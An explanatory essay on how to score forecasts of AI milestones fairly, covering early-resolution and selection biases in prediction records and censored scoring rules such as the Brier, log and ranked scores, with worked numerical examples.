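Small percentages like these can matter when scores are close. Suppose two systems give identical forecasts except on the leaked questions, which all resolved "yes" and to which one system assigns 40% and the other 100%. Their Brier scores on each of those questions are 0.36 and 0 (lower is better). Across the whole test, the second system's average score is lower by 0.014 if 3.8% of the questions are leaked and by 0.036 if 10% are. For comparison, on questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reported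 a Brier score of 0.108 for its ordinary combined forecast and 0.107 for a version that weighted forecasters by their records.

A system can benefit without having learned the trick. If it leans towards "yes" on long-range questions, it gets the same advantage as an early forecaster whose record is judged too soon. Paleka and colleagues did not show that any published system had gained in this way. They note that the ranking of systems could stay the same if all of them benefited equally, although some may exploit the flaw more than others.

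Test questions written from news reports have a separate problem, because journalists report what happened far more often than what did not. One set, by Dai and colleagues (2025), includes a question on whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions like these, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. It also got up to 80% right on four-choice questions from the same source, where guessing gets 25%.

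These results do not measure early-resolution bias. Writing a question because the event occurred biases the results even if the deadline is only a week away, and waiting for the deadline does not remove that bias.

### An error in the opposite direction

Early-resolution bias makes forecasters look as if they gave events too little probability. Hoga and Lehmann removed it from the Metaculus data by leaving out the 35 events with later deadlines, and found that forecasts of unscheduled events were still too high. When forecasters said 25%, 17.1% of unscheduled events happened, compared with 23.2% of scheduled ones.

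The gap could have come from differences in the questions' subjects. Elections accounted for 25.3% of the forecasts about scheduled events but 2.8% of those about unscheduled ones. Technology's share was 3.2% for scheduled events and 10.5% for unscheduled ones, and Russia's was 1.0% and 10.3%. If people are too excited about technology, or if one war took an unexpected course and settled many questions at once, forecasts about unscheduled events would look bad for reasons unrelated to timing.

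To deal with this, Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to be about an unscheduled event, and gave more weight to whichever kind of event was rarer within each topic. For example, if 10% of the events on a topic are unscheduled, each unscheduled event counts 10 times and each scheduled event counts 1.1 times, so the two kinds carry the same total weight.

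Different people might also choose different questions, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts of scheduled events with the same person's forecasts of unscheduled events. They included 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 events of each kind and made at least 80 forecasts of each kind. For each person, they fitted a separate line relating forecasts to outcomes for each kind of event, then averaged the differences between the two lines across people.

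On a perfectly calibrated line, the share of events that happen rises by ten points when the forecast rises by ten points, so the slope is 1. Without either control, the slope was 0.095 lower for unscheduled events than for scheduled ones. Comparing people with themselves increased the difference to 0.131, and adding the topic weights left it at 0.129. The gap therefore can't be explained by who answered which questions, or by the topics that Metaculus records. With both controls in place, the fitted lines imply these average forecasts:

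| How often the events happen | Average forecast, scheduled events | Average forecast, unscheduled events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The extra error is about one point for unlikely events and almost nine points for likely ones. Straight lines fit less well at the extremes, and for unscheduled events that happen 90% of the time they give an average forecast of 100.4%, which is impossible.

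Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to forecasters wanting their rewards sooner. On Metaculus, the reward is mostly reputation. Despite the platform's scoring rule for questions that resolve early, forecasters can still get that reward sooner from a "yes" than from a "no".

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. People may instead overestimate how much will happen when an event has no fixed date, whatever the rewards. One check uses the 197 questions on which only a "no" could come early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup. Impatient forecasters should give probabilities that are too low on these questions, while people who overestimate how often things happen should not. The 28,667 forecasts on these questions were lower than those for scheduled events that happened equally often, as expected if forecasters were impatient, but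 the pattern was less clear. Most of the questions were about competitions, which ruled out using the full set of controls.

If impatience is the cause, the error should grow with the length of the wait. People make their first forecast on a question further ahead than their last, so Hoga and Lehmann reran the analysis separately for first and last forecasts. The difference in slope was 0.124 for first forecasts and 0.115 for last ones, a gap in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

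Sorting events by how long they took would bring back early-resolution bias. Many of the events that happened within a year of the forecast will have come surprisingly soon, and many of those that took longer will have come surprisingly late. Even a perfect forecaster would look too cautious on the first group and too bold on the second. It would be fairer to sort events by when each person expected them to happen, but the study has no record of that. Hoga and Lehmann expect the problem to be worse for long-range forecasts, though most of those on Metaculus had not yet resolved.

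Other data show a bias in the same direction. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of Metaculus and PredictionBook, another site where people record their predictions, significantly overestimated the chance of a "yes". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post, examined resolved markets on Manifold and found that prices three days after opening were about 8 percentage points too high on average. The overestimate shrank to about 6 points halfway through a market's life and 1 point near the end.

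The Manifold result deserves less weight. Its author decided to withdraw the post after a commenter pointed out that the markets were selected using information nobody had when the prices were set. Part of the overestimate may also come from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16.3% of which resolved "yes". When a market resolves early, Manifold also replaces its closing date with the resolution date. Researchers who download the data therefore can't use the closing date to find markets that still had time to run, so they can't easily measure early-resolution bias there.

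The two errors can cancel out. Lehmann warns that the bias can make good forecasts look bad and can also partly hide a real fault. Of the unscheduled events that forecasters rated at 25%, 17.1% happened. Suppose the data also included events with the same forecast that happened early, before deadlines that are still in the future. If these made up only 9.5% of the total, exactly 25% of the whole group would have happened and the forecasts would look perfect. If they made up 20%, about 34% would have happened, and a reader would tell the forecasters to raise probabilities that were already too high.

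## Choosing which predictions to score

The way to keep early-resolution bias out of a track record is to score a fixed list, a set of predictions chosen by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. Four rules are enough to draw one up:

1. Pick a source and a past date, and collect every prediction in that source as it stood on that date.
2. Keep the predictions that are still open, overdue or annulled.
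3. Score a deadline question only if its deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened.
4. Never select or sort predictions by what happened or by how long it took.

### Taking a snapshot

The scorekeeper can use every AI question on a forecasting platform, every dated claim in a book or every answer to a survey, as long as they pick the source before checking the outcomes. For example, someone working in December 2026 could take all the AI questions that were open on Metaculus on 1 January 2025, with that day's wording and combined forecast. The date matters because questions get easier to forecast as they near resolution. Fixing it also stops the scorekeeper from adding a question later because its answer turned out to be interesting.

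The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has kept a similar list since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades all of them as originally worded. The report counts 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Because they all came due after about a year, hits were not counted sooner than misses.

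Selecting predictions this way leaves few to score. Eight years of reports yielded 69 predictions, all from one team and none about events much more than a year away. A snapshot also omits later revisions, so a forecaster who moved from 2040 to 2030 a month after the chosen date gets no credit for the change. Scorers also have to exclude remarks that nobody wrote down until they came true.

The snapshot should include both sides of every disagreement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. An early collection of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. The same collection contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group of people who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years",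 "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two, so anyone using the data would have concluded that the group expected AI in about 70 years, whatever most of its members believed.

### Open, overdue and annulled questions

An overdue question has passed its deadline without anyone settling it. An annulled question is one the platform cancelled without an answer, usually because its wording did not fit what happened. Leaving both out can bias the record. AI successes are usually announced, but resolving a question as "no" requires someone to check that nothing met its terms. If most overdue questions are about milestones that AI did not reach, leaving them out makes AI milestones look more frequent than they were. Charles Dillon found a long backlog of overdue AI questions on Metaculus.

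Keeping these questions takes work and can lead to disputes, because the scorekeeper has to settle each one and graders can disagree widely. Kurzweil's admirers often cite 86% accuracy for one set of his predictions, but the programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts the accuracy of the same set at 7%.

Even careful graders have a lot of latitude. The State of AI Report's hit rate is 48% if partly right predictions count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. For its ten predictions from 2025, with two hits, five partly right and three misses, the rate ranges from 20% to 70%. The report's team grades its own work and advises readers to treat the partly right verdicts "with appropriate suspicion". Publishing both ends of the range is safer than choosing one. Graders can also score an annulled question once as "yes" and once as "no" to see whether the forecasters'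 ranking changes.

### Waiting for the deadline

Lehmann proposed the passed-deadline rule, which keeps only forecasts whose deadlines have passed and so excludes some questions with known answers. For example, under some resolution criteria, the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 has already settled whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030. The rule still excludes that question until 2030, along with every other question that has the same deadline. A version with a deadline at the end of 2026 can be scored in January 2027.

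The rule therefore withholds credit for more than three years from people who were right. More seriously, it discards the long-range questions people care about most. Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, collected 73 predictions that people made in 2025 about later years. Of these, 16 are listed under 2026, 8 under 2027, and 49 under 2028 or later. The last group includes Shane Legg's 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within three years and Andrej Karpathy's guess that it will take about a decade. On 1 January 2027, a scorekeeper who follows the rule will be able to score only the 16 predictions listed under 2026.

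Short-range questions are a poor substitute for long-range ones, because people who disagree about the distant future may agree about next year. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in the early 2030s and gives it a 3% chance of arriving next year, while another expects it around 2050 and gives it a 1% chance. If it does not arrive, the second forecaster moves ahead by 0.03 bits. It would take 34 such results to build a lead of one bit.

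When questions have distant deadlines, Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year instead of a single total. A scorekeeper can then score the years that have passed without waiting for the rest.

### Sorting by outcome

Even with a complete list of predictions, a scorekeeper can get a biased result by grouping them by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* illustrates this with a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of about 10,000 products. Even if every forecast is exactly right, sales vary from day to day. A product that sells an average of two units a day will sell none on 13.5% of days if customers buy it independently. A manager who checks only the products that sold nothing will therefore conclude that the forecasts were too high, while one who checks only the day's bestsellers will usually conclude that they were too low.

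Grouping products by their forecasts avoids the problem, and Lerch and colleagues also recommend it. If the forecasts are sound, products forecast to sell two a day will sell about two on average. For AI milestones, this means taking all the events that forecasters gave a 30% chance and counting how many happened, instead of starting from the ones that came early or late.

The drawback of this rule is that it excludes the question most people ask after a breakthrough, which is who saw it coming. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey to study how well people who saw something coming forecast in general. The well-known forecasters who had a big success by defying the consensus were the worst over the whole period, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just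 lucky*.

One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters. Denrell and Fang's paper, *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derives the same pattern from a formal model and also reports it in two laboratory experiments.

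In a made-up example, an event has a 5% chance of occurring each year. Ten forecasters put it at 90% every year, and ninety others put it at 5%. Over 20 years the event happens once, and only the ten look good that year. But their average Brier score for the whole period is 0.77, against 0.05 for the other ninety (lower is better).

The finding needs some care when applied to AI. Inflation figures are published regularly, so a bold forecaster's misses accumulate in public. A famous problem is proved only once, and the person who predicted the proof may have no other record to check. Someone who gave high odds to many of the milestones that came early in 2025 and 2026, and low odds to those that did not come, has much better evidence of skill than someone with one spectacular hit. Telling these two forecasters apart requires a list that includes the failures.

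### Predictions that nobody publishes

People who expect nothing to happen soon publish few dated predictions. Some think the technology is impossible or irrelevant, and others find their long-range dates too uncertain to state. So a scorekeeper can follow every rule for a fixed list and still include very few predictions from these people.

AI Impacts adds several reasons why early dates get more publicity. Writers want to surprise their readers, and people who expect human-level AI in ten years have more cause for concern than people who expect it in a hundred. Some opinions are also never stated as predictions. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI to arrive in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will include it. The others have no reason to mention it, so their views won't be recorded as predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias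 from optimistic experts* points out that people who are optimistic about progress are also more likely to become AI researchers.

The review *Timelines to transformative AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran into this difficulty. Its compiler started with a list of well-known people and searched for their recent predictions, but many had made none. The resulting sample was heavily skewed, the compiler suspected towards short timelines, so the compiler looked for the economist Robin Hanson's views. This widened the range of opinion, but because Hanson was chosen for what he believed, the list can't show how common each view is.

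Surveys have less of this problem, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes little effort. AI Impacts found that the median date for human-level AI was later in surveys than in public statements, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate". This difference doesn't show which source was more accurate.

A surplus of early predictions can make either early or late forecasters look better, depending on when someone reads the record. Until the deadlines pass, the early predictions can only resolve as hits. Afterwards, all the ones that failed become misses at once, and the record contains few failed predictions from late forecasters to compare them with.

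### Lists that favour sceptics

Jessicata's review of predictions about 2025 covers twelve claims whose deadlines had passed. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false. Nine of the false claims overestimated AI, and the tenth, Jessicata's own from 2023, underestimated it. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI systems, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025.

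Jessicata describes the predictions collected each year as a "convenience sample" and prefers specific claims about the near future because they can be checked sooner. Choosing predictions this way introduces the selection effect that counts against early forecasters. The review is good evidence that these forecasts were too bullish, but it can't show how wrong AI forecasters were in general, since nobody knows how many quieter predictions it left out.

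Fame was the test for inclusion in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked four of them as misses:

| Forecast | Target date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI will make radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky: AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Hit |
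| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |

Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had a bet about the gold medal with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The table lists a hit for Yudkowsky but no miss for Christiano. AI Impacts found the same omission in the case of Kurzweil and Kapor.

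The site does not count its six open forecasts until they are settled. This has not skewed the hit rate so far, because all five verdicts came after the target dates. But the site rates three of the open forecasts as "on track", and two of those have a target date of 2029. If all three came true early, the hit rate would rise from one in five to four in eight, while Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away would still be pending. The site's results would then have favoured sceptics in 2026 and forecasters who expected AI soon a year or two later, without any change in method. Waiting until each target date to give a verdict would prevent that.

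The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) excludes correct predictions by design. Patrick Grady started it, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, and its entries go back to 1958. Each entry is either "open" or "closed (falsified)". The archive's *Methodology & scope* reserves the closed category for predictions that the forecaster has retracted or that events have publicly proved wrong, so there is no category for a forecast that came true. The archive accepts only predictions that advanced AI will arrive or will have severe effects, so it excludes a 2016 prediction that computers would not reach some ability by 2026, whether or not that prediction was right.

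The archive is useful as a history of overconfidence, and its name accurately describes its contents, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Readers who consult several such lists may also find duplicates, since Hinton's remark about radiologists is in both the archive and the AI Forecast Ledger.

Sceptics also make predictions that fail, but lists like these leave them out. Luu reviewed the record of Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to be fired, but the app reached 750 million by the end of the year.

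Luu's choice of predictions wasn't perfect either. An earlier Reddit list of Zitron's failed predictions seemed possibly cherry-picked, so Luu had ChatGPT suggest predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped claims that could not be false. The Reddit list included a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Scorers need to check the original wording of each prediction, whichever side made it.

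### Predictions that something will take a long time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, also published a fixed list. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In many of them he predicted that an event would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Like Daniel Litt's bet on AI and mathematics, such a prediction can be proved wrong before its date but can't be proved right until then, so scoring only the resolved predictions would bias the results against Brooks.

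Brooks avoids this partly by announcing some results early. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, July 2026) gives verdicts on seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028. Six were "no earlier than" predictions that Brooks marked as correct. For example, Brooks had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Brooks had also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and Waymo, the leading company, planned to be in ten by the end of 2026. Brooks conceded that the seventh prediction, that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic.

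These verdicts are probably right, but Brooks reached most of them by picking out predictions that looked safe. Doing this often enough would create the opposite of early-resolution bias, because a sceptic's successes would enter the record early while doubtful cases stayed open. Waiting would have delayed the verdicts by at most 18 months. The 19 remaining predictions all have dates of 2030 or later, and five of them are that the event will not happen before 2050.

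How Brooks judges an apparent failure matters more. In 2018, Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo seems to offer that already. Brooks replies that companies had promised self-driving cars, while Waymo has remote staff who give its cars instructions, and calls this kind of reasoning "hemming and hawing". Another grader could fairly record a miss. For the prediction about 50 cities, though, Brooks loosened the definition and agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made that prediction easier to refute.

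Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. They are weak evidence about today's AI systems, because most concern vehicles, robots and rockets. The most relevant one was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as fulfilling it, but admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing and that he was lucky with the date.

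### What a missed deadline hides

Scoring a forecast only as "missed" leaves out how late it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and that forecast failed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates its agents' solution to 5 September 2026, about eight months after the deadline. OpenAI describes the system only as an internal model, so the forecast might have failed on its wording even if the proof had come in time.

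The choice of deadline can decide who looks right. Leave the type of model aside, and suppose the forecaster who said 60% for 2025 would have said 80% for the end of 2026, while a sceptic gave 2% and 5%. Their Brier scores would be:

| Deadline | Solved by then? | Early forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No | 0.36 | 0.0004 |
| End of 2026 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.45 |

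The sceptic wins easily on the first question and loses badly on the second. A scorekeeper who has forecasts for several deadlines should score them all once the deadlines have passed, because scoring only one may reward whoever happened to be right about that deadline.

Forecasts of test scores have the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In 2025 an online commentator called chatgpt21 predicted that AI would score 75% on it by the end of the year. The exam's own makers had written that more than 50% by then was "plausible", according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Both expectations were too high for 2025, but scores kept rising:

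| Date | Best reported score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | 8.3% | OpenAI o1 |
| End of 2025 | 37.2% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 12 February 2026 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| November 2026 | 74.2%, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The last figure comes from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026). At the deadline, the forecast of 75% was wrong by 38 percentage points, about half the predicted score. Eleven months later it was wrong by less than one point, but a strict grader would still have had to count it as a miss. How close it came also depends on who runs the test. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which tests models independently, the highest listed score was 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecast of a score should specify whose test counts and whether the model may use tools.

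The State of AI Report attributes its misses to timing more than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. The next edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The team still counts the prediction as a miss because it believes a forecast must be able to fail on timing.

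That is the right policy, because counting a miss as a hit once the event happens helps only one side. Everyone who predicted a milestone too early would be counted as right when someone reached it, while the people who correctly said "not by 2025" would gain nothing. A better record keeps the miss and notes the delay next to it. For the Millennium problem, the delay was eight months. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates that event to 1997, a delay of 29 years.

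Average delays also have to be read with care. A delay can't be measured until the event happens, so the average leaves out forecasts that are still overdue. For example, it would omit Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That forecast is now 41 years overdue.

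## Scoring what has not happened yet

Waiting for every question's deadline gives a fair record but ignores evidence that is already available. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and it doesn't arrive by then. That counts against the forecast even if the question stays open until 2040. With a forecast distribution, a scorekeeper can score the miss before the deadline, because the distribution gives a probability, 1 − G(c), to the event not happening by the cutoff date c.

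*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out a general method for scoring forecasts at a cutoff date, c. The scorekeeper keeps the probabilities for dates up to c and merges all later dates, including "never", into one outcome, "not by c". Under a proper scoring rule applied to this shortened forecast, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities for dates up to c. How they divide the remaining probability among later dates does not affect the score.

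The Brier score, the log score and the ranked score all work this way. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, the true average wait is 20 years, the early forecaster expects 5 and the late forecaster expects 20. After five years, 221 events have happened and 779 are still open. The early forecaster scores better if the scorekeeper counts only the 221.

### The Brier score at the cutoff

The simplest method treats each forecast distribution as a single forecast of whether the event will happen by c. The score is (G(c) − outcome)², and lower is better.

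1. The early forecaster gave each event a probability of 1 − e^(−5/5) = 0.632 of happening within five years. The late forecaster gave it 1 − e^(−5/20) = 0.221.
2. On the 221 events that happened, the early forecaster scores (1 − 0.632)² = 0.135 and the late forecaster scores (1 − 0.221)² = 0.607.
3. On the 779 open events, they score 0.632² = 0.400 and 0.221² = 0.049.
4. Over all the events, the early forecaster averages 0.221 × 0.135 + 0.779 × 0.400 = 0.341. The late forecaster averages 0.221 × 0.607 + 0.779 × 0.049 = 0.172.

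The forecaster who correctly predicted a late date now wins. The method needs only one number per question, so it also works for forecasters who never drew a full curve. Hoga and Lehmann recommend a similar step when writing questions. They would ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January, rather than when it will invade, and reward nobody before that day. This also removes the temptation to predict early dates to get credit sooner.

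The score ignores timing within the window. A forecaster who expected an event in the first month and one who expected it in the fifth year get the same score if both gave it the same chance of happening by the cutoff. Hoga and Lehmann note that asking about several dates recovers some of the lost detail.

Skill on rare events also does little to improve a Brier score, as Paleka and colleagues show with a set of 100 questions. Half are toss-ups, and half are about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the toss-ups scores 0.125. Someone who says 5% on every rare event but lowers their average on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which is better. A list that mixes likely and unlikely AI milestones has the same problem, so it helps to report the two groups separately.

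### The log score with open events included

The log score, where higher is better, uses the exact dates of events that happened. An event at time T still scores ln g(T), and an open event now scores ln(1 − G(c)).

1. On the 221 events that happened, the averages are −2.09 for the early forecaster and −3.12 for the late one, as before.
2. On each open event, the early forecaster scores ln(1 − 0.632) = −1.00 and the late forecaster scores ln(1 − 0.221) = −0.25.
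3. Over all the events, the early forecaster averages 0.221 × (−2.09) + 0.779 × (−1.00) = −1.24. The late forecaster averages 0.221 × (−3.12) + 0.779 × (−0.25) = −0.88.

The late forecaster leads by 0.51 bits per event, whereas the early forecaster led by 1.48 bits on the resolved events alone. Nearly all of the new lead comes from forecasting whether the event would happen by the cutoff. The timing of the 221 events contributes less than 0.01 bits.

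This score requires a probability density, which many forecasters don't provide. If a forecaster gives only three points on a curve, the density between them depends on how the scorekeeper connects them. A single event can also ruin a forecaster's score. Someone who gave no probability to any date before 2030 scores minus infinity if the event happens in 2026. That penalty may be fair if the forecaster was certain, but not if the survey offered no dates before 2030.

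A log score also means little by itself. If the scorekeeper measures time in months instead of years, each density is divided by 12 and the averages become −1.79 and −1.43, but the gap between the forecasters stays the same. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) similarly found that log scores in simulated medical data depended on the share of censored cases and on how finely they divided time when estimating the density. The ranking of the models was stable when they changed the time divisions. Log scores are therefore useful for comparing forecasters on the same list, but not for comparing one list with another.

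### The ranked score

The continuous ranked probability score, or ranked score for short, uses the whole curve up to the cutoff:

∫ from 0 to c of (G(t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt

The term 1{T ≤ t} is 0 before the event happens and 1 afterwards. At any time t, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the event happen by t?", so the ranked score adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline up to c. The score is in years, and lower is better.

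If F(t) is the true probability that the event happens by t, and G(t) is the forecaster's probability, the expected Brier score for that deadline is F(t)(1 − F(t)) + (G(t) − F(t))². The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is the forecaster's squared error.

1. The late forecaster's curve is the true one, so the second part is zero. The first part is the integral from 0 to 5 of e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/10), which is 4.42 − 3.93 = 0.49 years.
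2. The early forecaster has the same 0.49 years plus the integral of (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))², which is 0.39. The total is 0.88 years.

The late forecaster wins on all three scores once the open events count:

| Score | 221 events that happened: early / late | 779 open events: early / late | All events: early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.135 / 0.607 | 0.400 / 0.049 | 0.341 / 0.172 |
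| Log (higher is better) | −2.09 / −3.12 | −1.00 / −0.25 | −1.24 / −0.88 |
| Ranked, in years (lower is better) | 1.01 / 1.91 | 0.84 / 0.09 | 0.88 / 0.49 |

These scores do not favour late forecasters in general. If the true average wait were 5 years, the early forecaster would do better on all three, scoring 0.233 against 0.401 on the Brier score, −1.65 against −2.05 on the log score, and 1.00 against 1.39 years on the ranked score.

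The ranked score is less severe than the log score, because the penalty for any single event cannot exceed the length of the window. It can also rank forecasters when most events never happen. Taggart and colleagues used it to compare two Australian systems that forecast when a river will first reach flood level in the next seven days. In more than 81% of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the week. One system still scored better, with 3.29 hours against 3.74 for the other.

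The scorekeeper must stop the integral at c for every event, including those that have happened. An earlier version, called the survival-CRPS, stops at c only for open events and uses the full curve for the rest. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which the survival-CRPS fails, and Taggart and colleagues give another.

In the example of 1,000 events, this scoring rule gives the early forecaster 0.95 years and the late forecaster 1.83, so the early forecaster, who is wrong, again gets the better score. The rule penalizes the late forecaster on events that happen for having spread probability over the decades after the cutoff, but it doesn't penalize the early forecaster for those decades on events that stay open.

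### Choosing the cutoff

A forecaster whose probabilities are correct has the best expected score at any cutoff, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on the cutoff. Taggart and colleagues simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products. One forecaster knew little about each product but used that knowledge correctly. Another knew more but expected the unknown part of each lifetime to last three times too long. With a cutoff at six months, the better-informed forecaster had the better (lower) ranked score, 0.38 against 0.44. With a cutoff at twelve months, the less-informed forecaster was slightly ahead, 0.92 against 0.94. Plotting the average Brier score for each possible deadline shows where the lead changes.

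The cutoff date must not depend on the events being forecast. If people check a record only after a breakthrough, they will always find that the breakthrough has happened. A date fixed in advance, such as 31 December each year, avoids this.

Filling in the open events with each forecaster's own expectations is also a mistake. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested scores that do this by weighting censored cases, those still open, with the forecast being evaluated. In one of four simulated settings, three of these scores ranked the true forecast last of five. Scores that handled censored cases independently of the forecast ranked the true forecast first in all four settings.

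No interim score can test what a forecaster said about dates after the cutoff. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a medical study that follows patients for only two years, so any five-year risk must be extrapolated. Two forecasters who both gave a milestone a 5% chance by 2026 get the same score in December 2026 if their curves match up to then, even if one gave it a 90% chance by 2035 and the other gave it 20%.

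### How many questions it takes

The correct forecaster wins on average but can lose when the list of events is short. In the example, the late forecaster has the better log score after five years about 86% of the time with five independent events, and about 98% of the time with twenty. Those forecasters differ by a factor of four, and comparing forecasters who disagree less takes more events. For medical models, Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases.

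Short records can also make late forecasters look better than they are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that predicting no change works well until a change comes. Its example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which has an 82% chance of not happening in ten years. After ten years without one, a forecaster who said 0.1% every year would be only 0.28 bits ahead of one who correctly said 2%. When the catastrophe came, the forecaster who said 2% would gain 4.3 bits on the other in a single year. A small lead from years when nothing happened is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast a rare breakthrough.

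### Questions opened at different times

Each question needs its own scoring period, which runs from the forecaster's answer to the cutoff or the question's deadline, whichever comes first. In the example, the late forecaster gives an event a 22.1% chance of happening within five years and a 4.9% chance within one year. The early forecaster gives 63.2% and 18.1%. For ten questions opened five years ago and ten opened one year ago, the late forecaster expects 2.7 events by now and the early forecaster expects 8.1.

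Jonkers and colleagues show that scorekeepers can use a different cutoff for each case without further adjustment if the study's design fixes those cutoffs. Anything else that ends a record must be unrelated to when the event would have happened. For example, if a platform drops questions once a milestone looks out of reach, the remaining questions will make progress look faster than it was.

Under the ranked score, the maximum penalty is five years for a question that has been open for five years, but only one year for a question opened last year. To make the questions count equally, a scorekeeper can divide each score by the length of the question's window, which is fair as long as that length doesn't depend on the outcome.

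Two people may also have answered the same question at different times, say 2020 and 2024. The second person knew that the event hadn't happened in the first four years. To compare the two forecasts from 2024 onwards, the scorekeeper updates the older one for that fact alone. If G(t) is the older forecast's original probability that the event happens by t, and s is the later starting date, the updated probability is (G(t) − G(s)) / (1 − G(s)). Someone who in 2020 gave 20% by 2024 and 60% by 2030 would be treated as giving 50% by 2030. The 2024 forecaster still had four more years of news, so narrowly outscoring the older forecast is not impressive.

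### Expected and observed counts

Scores show which forecaster did better, but not whether a forecaster expected events too early or too late. To check this, the scorekeeper adds up G(c) over all the questions to get the number of events the forecaster expected, and compares it with the number that happened. In the example, the early forecaster expected 632 events and the late forecaster expected 221, which is the number that happened.

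To judge whether a gap could be luck, the scorekeeper needs to know how much the count would vary if the forecasts were right. For independent events, the variance of the count is the sum of G(c)(1 − G(c)) over all the questions, and the standard deviation is its square root. The standard deviation for the early forecaster is about 15 events, so a shortfall of 411 can't be luck.

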